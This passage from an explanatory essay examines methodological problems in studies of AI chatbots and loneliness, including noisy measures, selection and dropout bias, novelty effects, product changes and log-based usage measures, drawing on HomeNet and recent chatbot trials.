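$$\beta = \frac{r_{UY} - r_{XU}\,r_{XY}}{1 - r_{XU}^2} = \frac{0.21 - 0.113}{1 - 0.049} \approx 0.10$$

With a perfect first survey, the top line would be 0.21 − (0.3 × 0.7) = 0, and the estimated effect would correctly be zero. With the noisy survey, the estimated effect of chatbot use is a 0.10 SD increase in loneliness for each standard deviation of use. A larger sample would not remove this error.

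If lonely people used chatbots less, with a correlation of −0.3, the same arithmetic would give −0.10 and a useless chatbot would look beneficial.

A reliability of 0.54 is realistic for a short questionnaire. The figures below come from applying the standard formula for shortening a test to a hypothetical twenty-item scale with a reliability of 0.90, assuming that all the questions are equally good. The false effects are based on the same two correlations as before.

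| Questions in the first survey | Reliability | False effect of chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

HomeNet scored loneliness from three questions, and the measurement error in that score could explain the study's coefficient of 0.15 only if lonelier people used the internet more. The HomeNet team found no sign that they did. A true correlation of 0.3 between loneliness and internet use would have appeared as about 0.22 in the survey data, and a sample of 169 would have detected it about four times in five. A true correlation of 0.1 could easily have been missed, but it would have produced a false effect of only about 0.03. So recruiting families who had not sought out the internet probably protected the 1998 result from most of this error, though not from the problem of teenagers having a bad year.

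The chatbot panel is more exposed to selection bias, because Folk and Dunn found that isolation does predict later use and measured it with a single question. A within-person model would not solve this. If Maria has a miserable spring and uses the chatbot more, but the question captures only part of her misery, the model will attribute some of the loneliness that follows to the extra hours with the chatbot.

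The error could also explain why greater use predicted later isolation but not a later fall in social connection. In the Association for Psychological Science article, Dunn suggests instead that a person's sense of social connection is part of a stable self-image, which a few months of chatbot use would not be expected to change. That is plausible, but a broader measure, like the one for social connection, usually has less noise, so it would also leave less room for a false effect. Asking several questions about isolation in every survey would help settle the matter, because researchers could then estimate the noise and correct for it.

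### Matching Replika users with other people on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, tried to address selection by finding similar people who did not use a companion chatbot. They identified Replika users by searching a Replika forum on Reddit for phrases such as "my Replika", then collected what each user posted anywhere on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post or comment in a Replika forum.

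The comparison groups came from forums about ChatGPT and similar assistants, forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and two general forums, one about films and one about cute animals. For each person, the team calculated a propensity score, which is the estimated probability that someone with their earlier posts would be a Replika user. The score was based on how often they had posted, their vocabulary, and how much they wrote in ways typical of people who are lonely, depressed or anxious. The team then compared 1,984 Replika users with people in the comparison groups who had similar scores.

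The researchers measured loneliness from people's posts, not with a questionnaire. They trained software on posts from a forum for lonely people and used it to estimate what share of each person's posts expressed loneliness. After the first Replika post, this share was 63% to 106% higher among Replika users, depending on the comparison group. These percentages look large because few posts express loneliness in the first place. In a regression on the same data, the share rose by roughly half a percentage point relative to the comparison groups. Language typical of depression and suicidal thoughts also rose relative to all three groups in that regression.

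The published before-and-after figures for each group suggest a less alarming picture. Expressions of loneliness hardly changed among Replika users (0.03), while in the comparison groups they fell by 0.30 to 0.47 on the same measure. The apparent harm therefore comes almost entirely from the improvement in the comparison groups.

Perhaps Replika prevented them from sharing it. But matching can create the same pattern if the earlier measurements are noisy, much as a noisy first survey does. Suppose Replika users typically express loneliness in 2% of their posts and other Reddit users in 1%. To match a Replika user, the researchers need a film fan who also reached 2% last year. Some film fans at that level are always lonely, but others just had a bad year. The next year, the ones who had a bad year drift back towards 1%, while the Replika users stay at 2%. The gap looks like harm from Replika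 even though Replika had no effect. The team checked that the groups had been on similar paths before the first Replika post, but that check might not reveal this problem.

The starting date is also a problem because it marks when someone first posted in a Replika forum, and they may have used the app for years by then. Yuan and colleagues mention that many users were distressed when Replika abruptly removed its erotic role-play feature. Someone who joined a forum to complain about this would count as a new user from that day. People also talk about being lonely in Replika forums. By definition, nobody had posted in one before their starting date, so part of the rise may reflect having a new place to discuss loneliness.

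Bereavement is another possible explanation. The team also interviewed 18 people who used companion chatbots. One of them had lost a partner and picked a celebrity character on Character.AI whose personality was similar to the partner's. Such a death could lead someone to a chatbot and also make them write about loneliness and grief for a year. Matching on earlier posts cannot account for a death that came just before the first Replika post. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such life events and that their study does not establish causality.

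### People who leave the study

Even if researchers start with two perfectly matched groups, the groups may not stay matched. Suppose 200 people all score 45 for loneliness, and researchers randomly assign half of them to talk to a chatbot, which has no effect. After a month, for unrelated reasons, half of each group have become lonelier and score 50, while the other half score 40.

In the comparison group, 10% of people skip the last survey, regardless of how their loneliness changed. In the chatbot group, 10% of those who became less lonely skip it, compared with 40% of those who became lonelier, perhaps because they blame the chatbot and are tired of the study.

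| | People who score 50 | People who score 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group, if everyone answered | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Comparison group, those who answered | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Chatbot group, those who answered | 30 | 45 | 44 |

The chatbot group's average is (30 × 50 + 45 × 40) ÷ 75 = 44, so the chatbot appears to have reduced loneliness by 1 point, or about 0.09 SD using the student figures. That is close to the size of the effects in several of the trials. If the people who became less lonely had lost interest instead, the same chatbot would have looked harmful. Researchers often check whether the people who left resembled the others at the start, but that check would show no difference here because everyone began at 45.

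In their week-long study, De Freitas and colleagues analysed only people who completed all seven days. Among them, loneliness was significantly lower after talking to the chatbot than in the comparison group on four of the seven days. This analysis excludes anyone who quit because they found the chatbot depressing. Loneliness also fell in the comparison group, which the researchers attributed to the repeated surveys. It could also have fallen partly because people who were getting lonelier had dropped out.

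Panels lose more people because they run longer. Hedrih reports that 979 of the 2,149 people in Folk and Dunn's study completed all four surveys and 466 completed three. The remaining third completed only one or two. If people whose isolation grew as they used chatbots more were the most likely to leave, the study understates the link between use and later isolation. It overstates the link if those people were more likely to stay because the surveys seemed relevant to them.

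Weighting is the most common correction. Researchers estimate how likely each person was to finish, then give each person who did finish a weight of 1 divided by that likelihood. Suppose the researchers in the invented trial had also surveyed people after two weeks and could already tell who was getting lonelier. In the chatbot group, 60% of those people finished, so each would count 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 times. Of the others, 90% finished, so each would count 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11 times. The 30 people who scored 50 would then count as 50 people, and so would the 45 people who scored 40. The average would return to 45, and the false benefit would disappear.

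Without the two-week survey, the researchers would know only that everyone had started at 45 and that 75% of the chatbot group had finished. They would give everyone who finished the same weight, so the average would stay at 44. Weighting assumes that, among people with the same recorded history, those who leave and those who stay would have had similar results. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Despite the name, leaving can be related to loneliness, as long as the recorded information accounts for the connection.

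Selection models replace that assumption with others. Researchers estimate one equation for loneliness and another for whether a person finishes the study, and they allow unrecorded influences to affect both. To do this, they usually assume that those influences follow a bell curve. The results are much more trustworthy if something affects whether people finish but not how lonely they are.

Researchers can create such a factor themselves, for example by offering a random half of the participants $50 for the last survey and the other half $5. If more people respond in the $50 group, and its respondents are lonelier on average, then the people who respond only for $50 are probably lonelier than those who would respond for $5. This still reveals little about people who would not respond even for $50.

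In their deactivation experiment, Zhao and colleagues relied on the missing-at-random assumption in both their main model and the weighted analysis they ran as a check. The assumption is easier to accept here than in a study with only a first and a last survey, because the team also asked about loneliness three times in between. But the last of those measurements came four days before the final survey. If someone became much lonelier after it and dropped out as a result, neither method would correct for the loss.

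## Novelty, experience and changing technology

Even a trial with a good comparison group and no dropout measures a technology's effects at one moment, and both the users' experience and the product can change afterwards. In HomeNet, heavier internet use was associated with rising loneliness up to May 1997, but not over the following nine months. If researchers knew why, they could better judge which early chatbot findings are likely to last.

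### Five explanations for the fading effect

At least five things changed for the HomeNet families between the first survey and the last:

- The novelty wore off. A family might have argued over the computer and stayed up late with it for the first few months, then gone back to its old habits.
- People learned how to use the internet. A teenager might have given up on chat rooms full of strangers and kept emailing a cousin.
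- The teenagers grew up, and some of them probably became happier for reasons that had nothing to do with the internet.
- Friends and relatives came online. In 1995, most of the people these families wanted to talk to had no email address.
- The services improved. Kiesler and colleagues write that the internet "changed markedly" and gave people a much greater choice of contacts, activities and information.

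If novelty or inexperience caused the harm, people who first went online later would also have had a bad start. If the cause was a lack of friends online or poor services, people who started in 1998 would have mostly escaped it. And if the harm faded only because the teenagers grew up, the internet may never have caused it.

The explanation about growing up is the easiest to check, because it implies that the effect faded mainly among teenagers. Kiesler and colleagues tested whether age made a difference and found only one notable difference, in stress. That counts against the explanation, though with 208 people they could have missed a moderate difference.

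Most of these changes could also happen with chatbots. Users get bored, learn what a chatbot is good for, grow older and receive better models. It is less clear that a chatbot becomes better company when a user's friends start using one.

### Why one group of families cannot settle it

The other four explanations fall into two pairs. Novelty and learning depend on how long a person has been online, while friends and services depend on the calendar. But for any one person the two are tied together:

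$$\text{years of experience} = \text{current year} - \text{starting year}$$

Everyone who started in 1995 had one year of experience in 1996 and three in 1998. Suppose the effect of heavy use on loneliness shrinks by $a$ for each year of experience and by $c$ for each calendar year. Between 1996 and 1998, the effect in this group shrinks by

$$2a + 2c = 2(a + c)$$

If the association falls from 0.15 SD to zero, then $a + c = 0.075$. Experience could account for all of that, the calendar could, or both could contribute. Surveying more people from the same starting year would give a more precise estimate of the sum but would not separate the two contributions. Kiesler and colleagues conceded this when they published the follow-up.

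A second group with a different starting year would help. The figures in this invented example are the effect of heavy use on loneliness, in standard deviations.

| | Effect in 1996 | Effect in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| People who started in 1995 | 0.15 (one year of experience) | 0 (three years) |
| People who started in 1997 | Not yet online | ? (one year) |

If the missing figure is 0.15, newcomers in 1998 fared as badly as newcomers in 1996, so experience explains the improvement. If it is zero, changes between 1996 and 1998 explain it. A figure in between would suggest that both contributed.

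This comparison works only if the two groups are otherwise alike, and people who go online two years later may be poorer or less keen on computers. It also cannot separate the effect of novelty from that of learning, or the effect of having friends online from that of the services available. Researchers would have to measure these directly, for instance by asking how many of a person's close friends had email.

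HomeNet had two starting dates, but most of the 1995 families were recruited through schools and most of the 1996 families through community organisations. A difference between the two groups could easily have come from how they were recruited.

The team's second study is a better candidate for the missing figure, because heavier internet users in the 1998 sample did not become lonelier on average. This suggests the year of the study mattered, although that sample also included fewer computer novices than the first.

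Later results are also inconsistent with steady improvement in the internet's effects. In the national survey that Kraut and other colleagues began in late 2000, heavier users again became more depressed, even though far more of their friends must have been online by then. It remains unknown why the negative effects in HomeNet faded.

### Novelty can make a technology look better or worse

A novelty effect occurs because a technology is new to its user, and it fades or changes with experience. People often assume that such effects make a technology look more beneficial than it is. For example, a woman who has just installed Replika may feel less lonely for a week or two because she enjoys finding out what it can do and showing it to her sister.

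Suppose a chatbot has no lasting effect, but the excitement of using it initially lowers loneliness by 4 points on the 20 to 80 scale, and this effect halves every week. A trial that ended after one week would find a benefit of 2 points. After four weeks, the benefit would be 0.25 points, too small for almost any trial to detect.

Early disruption can instead make a chatbot's lasting effects look worse than they are. A man who gets a companion chatbot might spend the first two weeks staying up late to talk to it and skipping football practice because he is tired. A month later, he might be back at practice and use the chatbot for only ten minutes on the bus. Researchers who studied only those first two weeks would conclude that the chatbot had isolated him.

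HomeNet may have captured some of this kind of disruption, since the families often needed technical help at first. But its first loneliness result covered one to two years, and many participants had lost their excitement long before the last survey in the 1998 article. Novelty could explain the result only if the early disruption did lasting damage, such as causing a friendship to lapse for good.

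### Relief after fifteen minutes

The most favourable chatbot experiments measured people within minutes of a conversation. In April 2023, De Freitas and colleagues recruited adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each of them one of five ways to spend 15 minutes. Everyone answered three questions from the UCLA loneliness scale before and after, scored out of 100.

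| How people spent 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The fall after YouTube was not statistically significant, while the falls after all three kinds of conversation were.

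The group that did nothing is a harsh comparison, because its members had to sit for 15 minutes without a phone, a pet or anyone to talk to. That made them lonelier, and few lonely people spend their evenings that way. The team also excluded 305 of its 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, mostly over one confusing question, and then dropped those who had recognised the disguised chatbot as a chatbot. Excluding people after the activity can make randomised groups less alike. De Freitas and colleagues report that the results held when they included the people who had failed the confusing question.

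A year later, the team ran the week-long study. One group talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day, and the other only answered the loneliness questions, which took about a minute and a half. Among those who finished, chatbot users' loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it. The biggest drop came on the first day, which suggests some novelty effect, but the drops on the other six days were all of similar size, so novelty does not explain all of the relief.

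The drop in loneliness after a session does not seem to have lasted until the next day. The team's estimates imply that the comparison group, which had no chatbot, had an average loneliness score of about 36 over the week, almost the same as the chatbot users before their sessions. If Monday's conversation had still been helping on Tuesday, the chatbot users should have started Tuesday's session less lonely than the comparison group. The gap between the comparison group's scores and the chatbot users' scores after a session also did not grow over the week.

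This matters because the amount of relief that carries over determines whether daily use adds up to anything. Suppose each session lowers loneliness by 6 points, and a fraction $r$ of that relief remains a day later. Someone who has used the chatbot daily for a long time would start each session lower by

$$6r + 6r^2 + 6r^3 + \dots = \frac{6r}{1 - r}$$

If half the relief remained each day, that would come to 6 points. If a tenth remained, it would be 0.7 points, however many months the person kept going. The week-long study suggests the fraction is small. The two-week trial of the chatbot Sam in *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) also suggests this.

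Relief from loneliness can be worth having even if it is gone by morning. Someone who dreads the hour before bed may reasonably want a chatbot for that hour. But temporary relief is a different benefit from a lasting reduction in loneliness, and a questionnaire about how someone feels right now cannot show which has occurred.

De Freitas and colleagues became more precise about this between drafts. In the 2024 working paper, they wrote that the chatbot "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week", but in the abstract of the 2026 journal article, they described "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". The working paper leaves open what happens over a much longer period.

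### Interest that fades while attachment grows

In an older experiment, Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis tested whether people could become friends with the chatbot Mitsuku as it became familiar over three weeks. Mitsuku had won the Loebner Prize for the best social chatbot four times by 2018. The 118 participants, mostly students according to Tilburg University, each had seven conversations with it. Feelings of friendship stayed low, while social attraction to Mitsuku, intimacy and the quality of the conversations all fell. After the first conversation, people found the chatbot predictable and enjoyed it less.

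The study, published in 2021, is now mainly of historical interest. Mitsuku relied largely on hand-written rules, so it had a much smaller range of replies than a modern chatbot, and people could exhaust them quickly. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the decline could have come from participants filling in the same questionnaire seven times.

By contrast, *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships*, based on interviews with 25 Replika users over 12 weeks, found that their relationships with the chatbot formed gradually. Better technology may not explain the difference, because these people were using Replika as a companion, whereas Mitsuku's partners talked to it for a study. People who get bored with Replika after a week are also unlikely to complete 12 weeks of interviews.

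A much larger experiment tested a modern language model on people who had not chosen it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions of one chatbot. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study.

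The versions differed in how hard the chatbot tried to form a relationship, for instance by joking, claiming feelings or showing an interest in the user. The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it wrote. They multiplied the vector by a number between −1 and +1. Positive values made the model warmer, negative values made it colder, and zero left it unchanged. In a preliminary test with 297 people, each step up made the chatbot seem more relationship-seeking, with little loss of coherence.

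On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only about 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A researcher who stopped after one session would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth more than twofold.

Only about half of that change came from people tiring of the warm versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session. The rest came from people growing to like the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19. So within the same trial, novelty raised the warm versions' early ratings and lowered the cold versions'. Boredom with the questionnaire can't explain this, because it would have moved both ratings in the same direction.

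Engagement and attachment also peaked at a warmth multiplier of about 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less.

Attachment persisted as the appeal faded. People with warm versions scored 6 points higher on sadness when conversations ended and about 6 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future. This sadness rose over the month in every group, slightly faster with the warm versions, while people felt less and less understood by the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern psychologists also see in addiction, where people keep seeking something they enjoy less.

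The evidence that attachment grew steadily is weaker than it sounds. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and people are often sorry when a routine ends. At the end of the study, 44% accepted an offer to say goodbye to the chatbot, twice the odds in a separate sample of people who had talked to it only once. That implies around 28% said goodbye after a single conversation, so much of the goodbye rate may be ordinary politeness. People were also not randomly assigned to the two samples.

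Kirk and colleagues also grouped participants by whether their liking and wanting of the chatbot had each gone up or down. They found that 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which they call a signal of dependency forming. Some people would fall into this group by chance because ratings vary from day to day, so the randomised comparison is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, it was about one extra person for every 11.

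People given the warm and cold versions did not differ detectably in loneliness. Their scores on a measure combining the eight-item UCLA scale with social ties were 0.04 SD apart (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10), so any effect of warmth over a month was probably no larger than 0.10 SD in either direction. But every participant had a chatbot, so the randomised comparison cannot show whether using either version for four weeks was better than using none.

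People assigned to discuss personal matters scored slightly worse (0.06 SD) on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing than people assigned to discuss British politics. This difference did not appear in the sample that had only one conversation, so a one-session experiment would have missed it.

### Are long-standing users affected more?

Four weeks is still short compared with the years that many people have now used ChatGPT. In the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI reduced loneliness more among people with older accounts (β = −0.109, p = 0.021). If the team expressed account age in SD units, the reduction was about 0.21 SD for people whose accounts were one SD older than average, and close to zero for people whose accounts were one SD newer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes a bigger part of people's routines over time,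 so stopping changes more.

This is plausible, and it would mean that short trials on new users miss much of the harm. But the result does not by itself show that the effect on any one person grows over time. The researchers randomly assigned people to stop using AI, but did not assign when they started. People who signed up in 2023 may be more interested in technology, or more likely to work alone at a computer, than those who signed up in 2026. Stopping could help the earlier users more even if it would have helped them just as much in their first month.

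Some people also stop using chatbots. Among those who opened ChatGPT accounts in 2023, the ones still using it every day three years later are those who found a use for it. If they tend to prefer asking a chatbot to asking a colleague, older accounts would be associated with a larger effect because the other users had left.

The whole trial took place between May and July 2026, so everybody with three years of experience had started in 2023, with the models and habits of that time. Comparing people with different amounts of experience is still useful, but as with the 1998 column of the HomeNet example taken alone, it cannot separate long use from an early start.

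Account age is also an imprecise measure of experience, since people can sign up and barely use a product for two years. Daily use made almost no difference to the effect of stopping (β = 0.002, p = 0.965). If harm built up with every hour, heavy users should have benefited more from stopping. Harm could still build up through habit, but the results together fit several explanations. The team had also planned its sample to detect an overall effect of 0.3 SD, and detecting a difference between kinds of user generally takes many more people.

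Stopping ChatGPT use can also have a novelty effect, because the first few days without it are unusual. In the trial, however, the gap between the two groups in daily social interactions widened over the two weeks. This is some evidence against a novelty effect, because early enthusiasm for the challenge would have faded.

A stronger test would repeat the experiment with several thousand new users. Researchers could ask a random tenth to stop for two weeks after six months of use, and a different random tenth to do so after two years. If the second group benefited more, longer use would explain the difference much better than personality would. Researchers could then recruit new users each year to find out whether the products had changed as well.

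### When the product changes during the research

The internet changed a good deal during the three years of HomeNet, but a chatbot can change overnight. A study that spanned Replika's removal of erotic role-play would have mixed the effect of having a companion with the effect of losing one of its features. A randomised comparison group would not solve this, because it would let researchers estimate the average effect over both versions of Replika, which may not describe the effect of either.

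More often, the product changes between the experiment and its publication. De Freitas and colleagues built their 2023 chatbot on a variant of GPT-3. For the week-long study in 2024, they used GPT-4 and added memory of earlier conversations and a feature that checked in on inactive users. The article appeared in a journal issue in 2026, when people were using much newer models.

Users' expectations may change too. In the 2023 experiment, people felt considerably less lonely after using the chatbot than they had predicted. In 2024, the predictions were close to the results on every day, and the chatbot did only slightly better than predicted over the whole week. De Freitas and colleagues think that ChatGPT's popularity may have raised expectations in the meantime. But the 2024 experiment also used a different chatbot and a different method, in which one group made the predictions and another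 used the chatbot, so the cause of the change is uncertain.

Kirk and colleagues avoided changes to the model during their trial by running a fixed copy of Llama 3.1, which its developer has released for download. The fall in engagement over four weeks therefore cannot have come from an update. The drawback was that the model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

They also measured how quickly the products were changing by giving the same 100 prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. Relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as their own chatbot with a multiplier of 0.28, not far from the 0.5 at which attachment peaked. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, assigned the scores, so they are only a rough guide to how the chatbots would seem to people. But if the trend is right, a trial of a typical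 2023 assistant tested a noticeably cooler product than people had two years later.

In the French trial, by contrast, Fréget and colleagues let each participant use any AI tool, so their finding of increased loneliness does not depend on one company's product. According to the registration, they planned to run the trial in January and February 2026, which gives a rough idea of which models were available. To find out whether some models did more harm than others, the researchers would need to know which ones each participant used.

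Researchers could record the version they tested with little effort. A useful record would include the exact model, the date, any instructions the developer had given the chatbot, and whether memory or voice was switched on, because companies can change the model, instructions or features without changing the product's name. Researchers could then tell whether two studies that disagree had tested similar chatbots.

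Enrolling people at different times would also help distinguish fading novelty from the effects of a change in the technology. Suppose 300 people start using a companion app in January and another 300 in March, and the company replaces the model at the beginning of June. If people typically lose interest in their third month, the January group will do so in March and the March group in May. If the new model causes a change, it will appear in both groups in June, when one is in its sixth month and the other in its fourth. A third group without the app would show whether mood improved in June for another reason, such as the weather.

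A company willing to help could also keep a random half of the participants on the old model for a few more months. Both halves would be equally experienced users at any given date, so any difference between them beyond chance would come from the update.

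## Weak measures, small effects and uses lumped together

Even when researchers know which chatbot they tested, they can measure loneliness badly, misjudge how much people used the chatbot, or average together very different uses. These problems matter more when effects are small, and most reported effects of chatbots on loneliness are small.

### What three questions can measure

HomeNet's loneliness score was the average of three answers, and the 1998 article gave its internal consistency as 0.54. Internal consistency is the extent to which people who score high on one question also score high on the others. The usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, depends on the number of questions, $k$, and the average correlation between them, $\bar{r}$:

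$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

With three questions, an alpha of 0.54 implies an average correlation of about 0.28 between questions, so a person's answer to one only weakly predicted their answer to another. Longer questionnaires are more reliable because the quirks of individual questions cancel out.

If the questions all measure loneliness, alpha roughly estimates reliability, so about 46% of the variation in HomeNet's scores would be noise. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.73 points, so the typical error in one person's score would be about 0.5 points (0.73 × √0.46). The estimated effect of heavy internet use was only 0.11 points, but a study can detect an effect smaller than the error in each score because the errors mostly cancel out across many people.

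This noise affects results differently depending on where it occurs. Random error in the final loneliness score does not bias the estimated effect in points, because it makes some heavy users look lonelier than they are and others less lonely. It does make the estimate less precise, and with a reliability of 0.54 a study needs nearly twice as many people (1 ÷ 0.54) as it would with a perfect measure.

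Noise in the outcome measure also makes an effect look smaller in SD units, because researchers divide by the spread of scores, which noise widens. With a scale reliability of 0.54, HomeNet's coefficient of 0.15 would correspond to 0.15 ÷ √0.54, or about 0.20 SD of true loneliness.

Error in the starting loneliness score, which studies control for, is more serious because it can create a false effect if lonelier people use a technology more. A randomised trial avoids this because both groups start out about equally lonely.

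### Which loneliness scores can be compared

Chatbot researchers have measured loneliness in very different ways.

| Study | Measure |
|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Three UCLA questions about the present moment, before and after a session |
| Folk and Dunn | One question about emotional isolation |
| Fang and colleagues | Eight UCLA questions |
| Kirk and colleagues | Eight UCLA questions, combined with a measure of social ties |
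| Guingrich and Graziano | Twenty UCLA questions |
| Zhao and colleagues | The 1996 version of the UCLA scale |
| Yuan and colleagues | Share of Reddit posts that express loneliness |

The results from Fang, Guingrich and Zhao's teams are reasonably comparable in SD units, because all three measured general loneliness with versions of the same scale. Momentary ratings do not belong in that comparison, because relief after a session may not last. The Reddit measure depends on what people choose to write about, so it can't be compared with any of the questionnaires.

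Even SD units can mislead, because they depend on how much the people in a sample differ from each other. At the start of their trial, Fang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.77 on a scale from 1 to 4. That would be about 15 points on the 20 to 80 scale, compared with 10.8 in the student sample used earlier. A fall of 1.1 points would be 0.10 SD among the students but only 0.07 SD among Fang's participants. Part of the difference in spread may come from the trial's shorter questionnaire, which is noisier. Researchers can avoid this problem by also reporting effects in points.

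### How much people say they use a technology

Exposure is often harder to measure than loneliness. In HomeNet's second study, by Kiesler and colleagues, self-reported internet use correlated with logged sessions at only 0.55 on one survey and 0.42 on the next. The self-report index had an alpha of 0.86, which means people answered its questions consistently, but not necessarily accurately.

The logs were also imperfect because they counted sessions regardless of length, so a parent who checked email four times registered more use than a teenager who spent three hours online in one sitting. The comparison included only the 114 and 106 people who had both kinds of data.

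If the logs were accurate and people's errors were random, a true association of 0.15 with loneliness would shrink to about 0.08 (0.15 × 0.55) on the first of those surveys and 0.06 on the second. Errors that depend on loneliness are worse. Lonely people might remember an ordinary evening online as longer than it was, which would make the internet look harmful even if it had no effect on them.

Chatbot trials can also measure use poorly. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI helped heavy and light daily users about equally, but they measured daily use by asking people to estimate it, and poor estimates could have hidden a difference. Two weeks after the trial, the people who had given up AI for 14 days reported using it for 0.43 SD less time than the other group. In the ChatGPT records that some of them shared, the difference was 0.11 SD (p = 0.80). That p-value implies a margin of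 error of almost 0.9 SD either way, so the records were too variable to confirm or refute what people said.

### What OpenAI found in its own records

A company can measure how people use its chatbot without relying on their memory. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) combined OpenAI's records with a survey, alongside the trial that Fang and colleagues reported. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk aloud with ChatGPT.

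The team followed two groups. The "power users" had, on at least one day, been among the 1,000 users who sent the most voice messages. The control users were a random sample of everyone who used the voice mode.

An AI model then examined over 3 million conversations for emotional content, so that no employee had to read them. It first ran broad checks for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. If a conversation triggered one of these, the model ran narrower checks, such as whether the user was seeking emotional support or the chatbot had used a pet name. The team also offered users an 11-question pop-up survey and received 4,076 responses.

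Emotional use was highly concentrated. Among about 6,000 mostly English-speaking power users, most rarely or never triggered a typical check for signs of it. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth of users, and in more than half of all conversations for a few people. Most people's rates stayed level or fell over time, while a small group's rose.

The survey answers partly support the automated checks. People who said they considered ChatGPT a friend also had more conversations with emotional content, although the team had both kinds of data for only about 400 users. Power users were slightly more likely than control users to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of each group did.

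Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional conversations with a chatbot tend to choose voice. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most checks flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text ones. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text in the trial, they found no clear evidence that voice users showed more emotion. Without the trial, the difference in the records could have been mistaken for an effect of talking aloud.

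### What the logs miss

ChatGPT's records don't measure how lonely a user is. The automated check detects lonely language, so it will miss a lonely widower who only asks for recipes. The records also don't show whether he phoned his daughter afterwards or whether he spends his evenings on Replika. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the small group with rising rates was responding to ChatGPT or to events in their lives.

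The checks are also sometimes wrong. One flagged message was enough for a whole conversation to be flagged, so long conversations had more chances to be flagged by mistake. When the team corrected for this using data from the trial, the heaviest users' rates fell relative to everyone else's, but the overall pattern remained.

Even time spent is partly guesswork. The researchers running the trial needed one method that worked for both typing and talking. If a person's next message came within a minute, they counted the gap as time spent. Otherwise they counted 15 seconds. Under this method, someone who sends messages 50 seconds apart is credited with 50 seconds for each gap, while someone who sends them 90 seconds apart because she reads each reply carefully is credited with only 15.

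| | Actual time from first message to last | Time counted by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Messages 50 seconds apart | 7.5 minutes | 7.75 minutes |
| Messages 90 seconds apart | 13.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

The careful reader spends almost twice as long with ChatGPT but is counted as a much lighter user. Phang and colleagues checked the formula against voice recordings and found that its estimates tracked the length of conversations but tended to be too low. They expected it to underestimate text conversations even more. This may help explain why text users averaged only 4.4 minutes a day in a trial that asked for at least five, and it may account for part of the gap in time between text and voice users.

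The trial found that heavier users were lonelier at the end, but it measured use imprecisely and let participants choose how long to chat. In Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, Jason Phang described the results as "correlations from a preliminary study".

### What people use chatbots for

A measure of total use, however accurate, combines everything people do with a chatbot. In the ChatGPT conversations analysed by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), practical uses dominated, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages. According to United Nations University, games and role-play made up 0.4% in the same study, and programming 4.2%.

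Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports a similarly low figure for a different product. In 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations, people had an emotional or psychological reason for talking to Claude, such as seeking personal advice, coaching or companionship. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of the total.

Those figures exclude creative writing, including fictional dialogue, because Anthropic regarded it as using Claude as a tool. Someone who spends every evening writing a love story with Claude as the other character might therefore not count. Anthropic also noticed that long coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship.

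In a later analysis of 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, Anthropic found that people asked for guidance on what to do in their own lives in about 38,000, or 6%. The analysis used a different definition, so it doesn't show that emotional use had doubled. According to University of Michigan LSA's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?*, 27% of these requests concerned health, 26% careers and only 12% relationships.

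The share can be far higher under a broader definition. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) classed conversations as personal if they were about anything other than work or coursework, such as a question about a rash or a translation from Urdu. By that definition, 55% to 64% of conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan were personal, and the share was rising in all four countries.

None of these percentages shows how many people use a chatbot for company. Suppose 100 people each send 100 messages, and 1.9% of the messages, or 190, are about relationships and feelings. Two people might have sent 95 each, which would look like a small group with an AI confidant, or 95 people might have sent two each, which would look like ordinary curiosity. The concentration that Phang and colleagues found suggests that the first case is closer to the truth.

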